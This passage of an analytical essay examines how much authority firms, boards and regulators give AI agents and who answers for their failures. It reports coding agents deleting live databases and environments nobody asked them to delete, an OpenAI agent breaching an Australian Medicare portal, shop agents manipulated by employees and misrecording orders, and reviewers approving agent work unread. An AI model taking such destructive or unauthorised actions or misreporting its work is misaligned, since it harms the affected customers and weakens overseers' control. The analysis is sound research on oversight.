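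| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. But the second row includes more authority than its label suggests. A kettle shop's agent that settled every refund under $100 according to a written policy would belong in that row, even if it decided most of the shop's refunds.

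Firms were more cautious about money. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

This probably has more to do with predictability than with accountability, the barrier that the IBM slide would lead us to expect. Financial firms have let conventional algorithms place orders for decades, even though nobody can dismiss or punish those either. But a firm can predict what a conventional algorithm will do and set its limits in advance.

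The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms and asked about all kinds of AI, including much older statistical models. Firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. Both editions give 2% for the highest level of autonomy, but the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in two years. If 100 firms had ten uses each and 20 of those 1,000 uses (2%) were fully autonomous, anywhere from two to 20 of the firms could have had at least one.

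The 2024 edition also shows that 84% of firms using AI had at least one person accountable for their overall approach to it. Most named at least three people or bodies as accountable for particular uses, which raises the problem of many hands again. Although these firms had people to hold accountable, they gave few systems full autonomy. One explanation is that accountable managers are cautious because regulators can punish them personally. Another is that firms didn't trust the technology. They rated the safety, security and robustness of AI models as the biggest constraint apart from regulation.

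Banking Dive reports that a June 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms, far more than the 2% in the British survey. The samples differ, but the gap is so large that the surveys' definitions of "autonomy" must also be very different.

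### What the builders of agents report

Engineers can describe an agent's limits more exactly than a company-wide survey can. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use.

About 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, engineers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself but can't change the plan.

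People also validated the outputs in 74% of the systems for which engineers answered the question. Some teams had a second AI model score each answer, then sent an expert the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. This kind of selective review made sense in the earlier worked example.

The engineers' reasons for these limits were mostly technical. When Pan and colleagues asked them for their top challenge in building agents, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. This is some of the best evidence that reliability held these projects back more than accountability did.

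There are reasons to be careful with this survey. Engineers naturally think about engineering problems, and a company's lawyers might have given a different ranking. The sample also leaves out every company that refused to deploy an agent because nobody would answer for it, so the survey will tend to understate how many companies were stopped by that barrier. Several teams were using Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Models have improved since then, so companies may now allow their agents more than ten steps.

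### What happens as people gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines records of what agents did, whereas surveys depend on what people say about their agents. One part of the study covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic had Claude classify each one.

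A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Both figures are less reassuring than they seem. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, for example because a transcript contained a message that the agent was only moderating, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

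The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of decisions. Suppose that for each case, the shop's refund agent makes 24 tool calls to read the complaint, the order and the returns policy, and then emails the customer a refusal. Every case ends with an irreversible action, even though only 4% of the agent's actions are irreversible. Also, nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a change, while customer service, sales and finance each made up only a few percent.

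The second part of the study covers Claude Code, where users must approve each action by default but can switch to full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This seems right, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

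These results are hard to explain if people withhold authority from agents mainly because they can't punish them. Claude Code is no easier to punish in a user's 750th session than in the first, but by then the user has seen hundreds of examples of its work and has learned which mistakes to expect. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without sudden jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people's trust was catching up with what the models could already do.

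But users of Claude Code may be willing to stop approving each action because somebody will check the finished code later. A refund agent's mistakes, by contrast, reach the customer straight away. Anthropic also has an interest in these findings, since it sells the agent and recommends that regulators not require people to approve every action.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to see who made the decisions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

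People who knew more about the task, and so were better able to judge the agent's work, let it do more between instructions. An expert's instruction typically led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. The study covers only sessions in which a person was giving instructions, so it leaves out agents that run automatically. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions there.

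### Software engineering as a test case

Software is a good place to test whether accountability alone can keep humans in charge. Programmers don't generally need a licence and few laws specify who must write or approve code, so if humans keep control, the law probably isn't the reason. Programmers also adopted agents early. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that 22% to 29% had used one, only months after such agents became common.

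In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that humans will keep control. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which a team decides what to build, writes it, and then tests it, releases it and answers for it. AI has compressed the writing stage, but they think deciding and delivering will remain hard to automate even as models improve.

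Narayanan and Kapoor give an economic argument for why humans would still have decisions to make. Once an AI system can make some decision well, every competitor can have it made just as cheaply, so it no longer gives a company an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated software can get. This argument doesn't rule out AI systems making the decisions that people leave behind, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow in number.

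The essay's argument about delivery is closer to Willison's rule about directly responsible individuals. Teams have to answer for what they release, so engineers need to understand it well enough to do so. The essay gives two reasons. The first is that today's AI is so unreliable that releasing important code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a team's survival. Better AI would weaken that reason. The second is that society can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, even if the technical barriers disappear. That reason could hold however much AI improves, but it is a recommendation, so it can't support a confident forecast that companies will follow it.

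Narayanan and Kapoor consider the objection that paying people to stay in control will cost too much. They reply that when a poorly supervised agent deletes a company's database, it makes the news because such carelessness is unusual. But carelessness can only make the news if it causes visible damage. If 1,000 teams release code nobody has read and one of them loses its database, the public hears only about that team. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem and call the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most critical gaps in what researchers know.

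Most of the essay is about jobs, which are also weak evidence of how much authority companies give AI systems. In the first year after New York added a question about automation to its mass layoff notices, more than 160 companies filed notices and none named automation as a cause. But a company could keep all its engineers and still let agents make most of the decisions the engineers used to make.

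Willison (2026) welcomed the essay but added that AI also helps him with deciding and verifying. He thinks his remaining contribution is a deep understanding of the problems and of the solutions that agents build for them. If that's right, he should keep authority over his projects because he makes better decisions than an agent would, whether or not anyone can hold him accountable.

### More code, few more releases

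The essay's main evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which found that AI agents have greatly increased how much code people write but not how much finished software they release. The paper studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

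Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the result as eight times as much code and 30% more releases, but the two numbers come from different comparisons. The eightfold rise in code is the effect of agents that work alongside a developer in real time, and the 30% rise in releases is the combined effect of those agents, older autocomplete tools and newer agents that work alone.

| | Real-time agents | All three kinds of tool together |
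|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 times as many | 17.3 times as many |
| Pull requests | 1.65 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.2 times as many | 1.3 times as many |

A pull request is a request for other people to review a change and add it to the project, and a release is a version packaged for users. The contrast is even sharper than described in the essay when the right numbers are compared.

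Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, this means

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

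where Y is the stage's output, X is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort available to deal with it. All three start at 1. If X rises to 8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.26. Making X infinite doesn't raise Y any further, to two decimal places. If H also doubles, Y reaches about 2.5. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a shortage of human effort can hold back output however much code the agents write.

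In the model, human effort is scarce at the later stages. The model doesn't include a reason why those stages need humans, and accountability is only one possibility. Engineers might hold back releases because they will have to answer for them, because the code contains mistakes, or because testing takes time whoever wrote the code. Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at. Better AI would remove those bottlenecks.

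Demand is another possible limit. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared, but total use of them in their first three months didn't rise. If few people want another app, a developer has little reason to release one, even if an AI system could do all the work and someone were willing to take the blame.

Counting releases may also miss some of the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as many features into each one without increasing the number of releases.

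The autocomplete results are the strongest reason to doubt that accountability explains the pattern. Autocomplete only suggests code as a person types, so a human is clearly the author and has accepted every suggestion. Yet it too was followed by 228% more code and only 10% more releases, so the bottleneck existed before agents did.

A better test would compare projects that differ in how accountable someone is for them. If accountability limits releases, AI agents should increase releases much more for hobby projects with no users than for software that customers pay for. If reliability is the limit, the gap between code written and software released should shrink for all projects as models improve.

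### Rules about who signs

Some software projects have rules that make a person accountable for AI-written code. Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line, on the grounds that only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits AI-written code must review it and take full responsibility for it, and names the AI tool on a separate line.

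This rule is based on accountability rather than doubts about quality, since even a perfect coding agent couldn't sign. But it still leaves agents a lot of authority, because they can design and write the whole change as long as a person reviews and certifies it. Like GitLab's rule about directly responsible individuals, it determines who is accountable for the work but puts few limits on who does it.

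It is also hard to tell from a signature how much the signer decided. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a small company where Claude Code runs with its permission checks switched off and records its changes under the engineer's name. Over four months, 29% of the company's 1,019 recorded changes listed an AI tool as co-author. Only two of the five developers used that label, so the true share of AI-assisted changes was probably higher. A reader of the other three developers' records could not tell which changes an agent wrote.

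The engineer at this company still has control, however. Each substantial change starts with a short specification and a test that the new code must pass. The engineer therefore decides what the software should do and how to tell whether it works, and the agent decides most of the rest.

### Whether approval is real

If a reviewer approves everything an agent proposes without examining it, the agent has the real authority. The best evidence on how often this happens is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

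The company reached the target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to review as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than humans did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

Romanchuk and Bondar predicted that roughly this would happen when agents propose more changes than people can check. The company's target probably made it worse. Engineers got credit for completed pull requests, so a reviewer who asked hard questions slowed everyone down.

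Yet the shares of changes that the company later had to undo or fix both stayed flat. The agents and automated reviewers may have become good enough for humans to skim their work safely, or faults may have been building up that nobody had noticed yet. A flat rate is also less reassuring when the number of changes doubles, because the company then has to undo about twice as many.

Neither an approval without a comment nor a high approval rate proves that nobody read the code. If an agent gets 95 changes out of 100 right, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 and one who never looked would approve all 100, so a company that saw an approval rate of 97% couldn't tell which kind of reviewer it had. Review times can mislead too. One measure, from He and colleagues, runs from the first human review until the change is merged or closed, which can include hours when nobody is looking at it.

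The company could find out by planting faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers catch. Wiles and colleagues did this with documents that managers reviewed, and the managers missed more than half of the errors. By that measure, the managers had some real authority over the documents, but considerably less than their job titles implied.

People reject a lot of AI-written code in public projects. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS*, Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026) examined 2,901 pull requests that AI agents wrote for mobile apps. Projects accepted 71% of the Android requests and 63% of the iOS requests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another dataset in which only 44% of agent-written code ended up in developers' commits. Those developers had volunteered to share their logs, so they may be more careful than most.

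Code review may also lead to fewer changes when AI is involved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations in which humans reviewed human-written code led to related code changes more often than those involving AI agents. But the second group includes both conversations where an agent wrote the code and conversations where an agent reviewed it, so the lower rate may be partly due to people ignoring automated reviewers.

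Reviewers in these projects have the same formal right to reject AI-written code as reviewers at the company with the target, but they have less to lose by using it. Someone who maintains a free app can turn down an agent's contribution with little consequence, and will have to maintain the code if they accept it. An employee who rejects a colleague's AI-written change slows progress toward a target that management is watching.

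## AI systems in posts of authority, and who answered for failures

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government gave an AI system a seat and a vote on the board of the national wealth fund. In August 2026, an AI system that manages a shop in San Francisco recommended dismissing an employee, who then lost the job. People could overrule both systems, and a person or company remained liable for what they did, although both cases seem to break the rule on the IBM slide. When AI systems have failed publicly, the company that used them has usually had to answer for the failure once outsiders discovered it, though customers and patients suffered much of the harm.

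### Boardrooms in Kazakhstan and Abu Dhabi

Samruk-Kazyna holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil, mining, railway and energy companies. Its only shareholder, the government, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that has voting rights and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI can vote on strategic and financial questions, among others, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). The board's decisions include buying large stakes in other companies and setting the terms of bonds, so SKAI has a formal say in far bigger decisions than any refund agent does.

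SKAI has only a small say, though. The board had seven human members at the end of 2025 and decides by simple majority. If everyone votes, SKAI can affect the result only when the humans split four to three. The attendance list in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, but not how it voted. Kazakhstan's prime minister chairs the board, and the government can remove any director early. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft stock-exchange document for the state railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis".

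The fund is also inconsistent about what SKAI is. It told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its 2025 sustainability report, lists only four independent directors, all human. Another part of that report, *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, describes SKAI as a platform that improves the board's analysis, which makes it sound like an adviser, though it also has a vote. The fund wants up to 70% of decisions to have "AI support" within two years, which is much less ambitious than having AI make them.

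Even that vote may be unlawful. Under Kazakhstan's company law, a director "may only be a natural person", and Delaware's law is similar. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a special law lets the government elect its directors. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer, argues in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this law covers who elects directors but not who is eligible. Ospanov also notes that the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot, which SKAI can't sign. Somebody has to upload its documents, configure it and sign for it. A court might treat this as delegation, and directors may not delegate their duties. Whoever does this work could also influence SKAI's vote.

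If SKAI cast the deciding vote for a disastrous purchase, the government could remove it from the board, but SKAI would lose nothing and couldn't pay for the damage. An AI law in force since January 2026 holds the people and companies that own, control or use an AI system responsible, according to their roles. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) write in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that claimants must rely on the ordinary rules for civil wrongs, and think it would be "virtually impossible" under those rules to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part. The fund could have avoided that risk by using SKAI's analysis without giving it a vote.

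International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight to its board in 2024 as a non-voting observer. It attends board meetings, assesses risks and monitors compliance, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which also reported the appointment. IHC still called the system an observer when it introduced a second version in 2025. The directors make all the decisions and are accountable for them. If they usually follow Aiden's advice, it has some real authority, like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, and it could even have more influence than SKAI.

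In 2014, a Hong Kong venture capital fund appointed an AI system called Vital to analyse biotechnology investments. Nikkei reported in 2017 that the fund treated Vital as a board member with observer status, because Hong Kong law didn't recognise it as a director. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*, however, describes Vital as having earned "actual voting rights".

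### Shops run by AI agents

AI shopkeepers have made many more decisions than SKAI, though much smaller ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Anthropic explained after the first phase that the agent's instructions included avoiding bankruptcy. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

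Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely ended the weeks of losses in the second phase. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so a human could stop any purchase. But it could make bad promises to customers without asking anyone.

Anthropic tried to fix this by giving Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many of the same weaknesses. Any company that hopes to replace a human reviewer with a second AI system faces this problem, because putting the second agent in charge won't make it notice mistakes that the first one misses.

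Human employees caught the worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that the CEO would have to approve this anyway. An employee also persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore Seymour to the post. If Claudius had signed an illegal contract, Anthropic or Andon Labs would have had to deal with the consequences.

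Andon Labs gave more authority to another agent, Luna, which manages Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened on 1 April 2026. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It has a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card. But Andon's founders had to sign the lease, and their staff still approve significant purchases, as Moneywise reports.

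Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that businesses run by AI agents have no human "decision-makers". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, explains that the shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. They therefore have a company they can sue. When it opened the shop, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." Another of its agents manages a café in Stockholm, which passed a Swedish labour inspection.

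Andon shared authority with Luna in the August dismissal of an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but forgot about it, and Andon's staff had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Andon had asked Luna to review the employee's record. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance from the company. Humans then checked the legal and ethical issues and carried out the decision, as Pandey (2026) confirms in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

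Andon nevertheless announced in a tweet, quoted by Pirate Wires, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". That exaggerates Luna's part, because Andon's staff raised the question, reminded Luna of the rule, gave it further guidance and made the final decision. Petersson said the team would have stepped in if Luna had got it wrong, and that a human supervisor might have acted sooner. If so, the employee kept the job longer because the manager was an AI system.

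Andon also had a reason to credit Luna with the decisions, since the experiment is more interesting if the AI system makes them. A company that wanted to avoid blame for an unpopular dismissal could give the same account.

Petersson doesn't think accountability will hold companies back for long. He says the danger for established firms is competition from companies with almost no humans, and he estimates that an AI system could replace a company like Walmart in about two years. This is the competition theory, and he has a commercial interest in it. In his own demonstration for Fortune's journalists, the agent faced dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded things as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Unreliability seems a bigger obstacle here than accountability, because Andon Labs was willing to answer for the agent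 throughout.

### Robotaxis

A robotaxi decides when to brake, turn or pull over, and a bad decision can kill someone. Waymo's remote staff can respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a path, but the company says the car remains in control of the driving. Nobody could approve each movement in time. The operator can take a car out of service, and a regulator can stop the whole fleet by suspending the operator's permits.

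When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer instead. Lawmakers made this change while leaving the car in charge of the driving.

Robotaxis are strong evidence against the idea that society won't let a machine make dangerous decisions unless the machine can be punished. They are weaker evidence against the slide's rule, which bars machines only from *management* decisions. Driving is a task, in Amodei's terms. The car chooses its lane, but Waymo's managers decide which cities it serves and how cautiously it drives.

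### Prescriptions and the staged removal of oversight

Utah lets AI systems make some medical decisions that normally need a licensed professional. In a pilot that began in January 2026, a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Human clinicians review its first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that it can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Malpractice insurance covers the system.

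A second pilot goes further and lets an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The company, Nolla Health, will reduce oversight in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a mistake before the patient gets the prescription? |
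|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | No, but the physician can still correct it |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No, and may never see it |

For the first 100 patients, the physician has the formal authority and, if the review is careful, much of the real authority. After that, the system has more of both. It is no easier to punish by then, so the physician's early approvals seem meant mainly to test how reliable the system is.

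A little arithmetic shows how much the early stages can reveal. If a system makes mistakes independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n prescriptions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After 100 prescriptions without a mistake, the true mistake rate could still be as high as 3%. At any higher rate, a record that clean would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, this upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using the product. It would be far too weak for a drug that can kill, because ruling out a fatal mistake rate of one in 10,000 to the same standard would take about 30,000 prescriptions with no fatal mistakes.

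The weekly sample is instead meant to detect when a working system gets worse. It can miss infrequent mistakes. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain a mistake in fewer than one week in five. But a sudden failure that made half of the prescriptions wrong would almost certainly show up in the first week.

These calculations assume that the physician spots every mistake. Utah could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first 100, marked so that they could never reach a patient.

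A company could introduce an AI refund agent in the same way. A supervisor might approve the first 100 refusals, review the next 400 the following morning, and then check only a sample. It would be wise to repeat the first stage whenever the vendor changes the model, for the same reason that Willison couldn't immediately trust Claude 4.7.

### Lattice's AI "employees"

In July 2024 Lattice, which sells human-resources software, announced that it would give AI systems official employee records. It said customers could set goals for each "digital worker", measure its performance and assign it a manager. Many HR professionals objected that this treated people as interchangeable with software. Three days later, Lattice said it would not pursue the idea further.

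Lattice retreated only from giving AI systems a job title. An employee record would not have given the systems any more power to make decisions, and Lattice's customers could go on using them without one. Each system would also have had a manager to answer for it, as Wiles recommends. The objections were mostly about the dignity of human workers, so the episode is poor evidence that accountability keeps companies from giving AI systems authority. The idea also came back, and by 2026 nearly a quarter of the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues worked at companies that listed AI agents on their organization charts.

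### Cruise

The clearest case of people losing their jobs over an AI system's failure involves a robotaxi. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. Regulators said the company had not initially told them about the dragging. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, told staff he took responsibility, and resigned in November. Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It later paid a federal safety regulator $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report, and reportedly settled with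 the pedestrian for at least $8 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. The human driver had fled, and months later the police still hadn't found them.

The victim had someone to hold accountable for what the machine did, but not for what the human driver did. The reason the executives lost their jobs also matters, because the permit decisions and the criminal fine were based largely on what people at Cruise chose to tell regulators. If Cruise had reported everything on the first day, the car's mistake would have been just as bad, but fewer people might have been punished. Most of the junior employees who lost their jobs had nothing to do with the car's mistake or the reporting.

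### PocketOS and Amazon

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described on X how a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had tried to fix a problem in a test environment by deleting what it took to be test data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Some rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the weekend helping them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

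When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. It sounded as if it was taking accountability, but this didn't help the rental firms. Crane blamed Cursor and also Railway, the company that hosted the database, for letting a single command destroy so much. Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions would no longer take effect immediately. If the data had been lost for good, PocketOS could probably have gotten little compensation from its vendors, because their liability is usually capped.

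Railway's change did more to prevent a repeat than punishing anyone could have. It will protect customers from careless human engineers as well as careless AI agents. But Railway made the change after a public complaint, which supports Masley's view that bad publicity gives companies a reason to fix their systems.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

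In March, after a several-hour outage on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report and said that AI tools had been involved in only one of the incidents it was reviewing.

If the report was right, requiring a senior engineer's sign-off suggests that Amazon expected experienced people to catch mistakes that others would miss. If it had only wanted somebody to blame, the engineer who submitted the change would have been enough, since Amazon can dismiss a junior engineer as easily as a senior one, and probably at less cost. The rule would work only if the senior engineers had time to read the changes.

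Amazon's phrase "user error" is accurate in the sense that a person had given the agent too much access. It also protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, which is the function Elish attributes to moral crumple zones. Whether the engineer was a moral crumple zone depends on how clear Amazon had made the risk and how easy the safer settings were to use.

### Health insurance claims at Cigna and UnitedHealth

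American health insurers provide the best-documented cases of people signing decisions that software had largely made. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) described a system that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to one of the company's doctors to reject. The doctors could sign rejections in batches without opening a patient's file.

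Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The supervisor in the earlier example needed eight minutes to understand a refusal, and at that rate the claims would have taken 40,000 hours. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting rather than AI, and that it sped up payment for routine treatments that patients had mostly already received.

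Cigna is right that this wasn't AI in the modern sense, but it is relevant because of the doctors' role. Many states require a doctor to make such decisions, and each of these doctors had a licence, a job and a reputation to lose. On paper, Cigna complied fully with the slide. The case shows how little a signature can guarantee. Patients and their doctors bore the cost of wrongly rejected claims unless they appealed, and policyholders later sued the company.

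The threat of punishment may have made matters worse at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. A subsidiary used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in rehabilitation after an illness or injury. Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimates, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

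These employees were accountable in a way that an AI system isn't, and this increased the algorithm's authority, because someone who thought a patient needed another week could lose their job for acting on that judgement. The recruiters in *From Tool to Agent* felt a milder version of this pressure when they had to justify departing from an AI system's recommendation. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions.

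Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't mean that 90% of all denials were wrong. The low appeal rate may matter more. If that figure is right, about 998 of every 1,000 patients whom the company refused didn't appeal, and the company would have had very little financial reason to find out how many of those refusals were mistakes.

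Rules later changed, partly because of these reports. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, told insurers in 2024 that they must base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm's prediction alone. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna's doctors were already signing its rejections, so the California law will help patients only if regulators check that the professional considers each case.

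### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules for AI.

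The agent had no authority over the portal, so a rule about who may make management decisions wouldn't have covered what it did. There was no doubt about whose agent it was. Accountability failed for about three months because the government didn't know there was anything to ask about, so the actor had, in Bovens's terms, no forum to answer to. Naming a responsible executive inside OpenAI would not have fixed this by itself, but a duty to report such incidents within days would have.

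### The failures compared

| Decision or action | Who formally held the authority | Who bore the consequences | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Cruise, under state permits | The pedestrian, Cruise, its executives and many other staff | California suspended the permits, and General Motors later ended the business |
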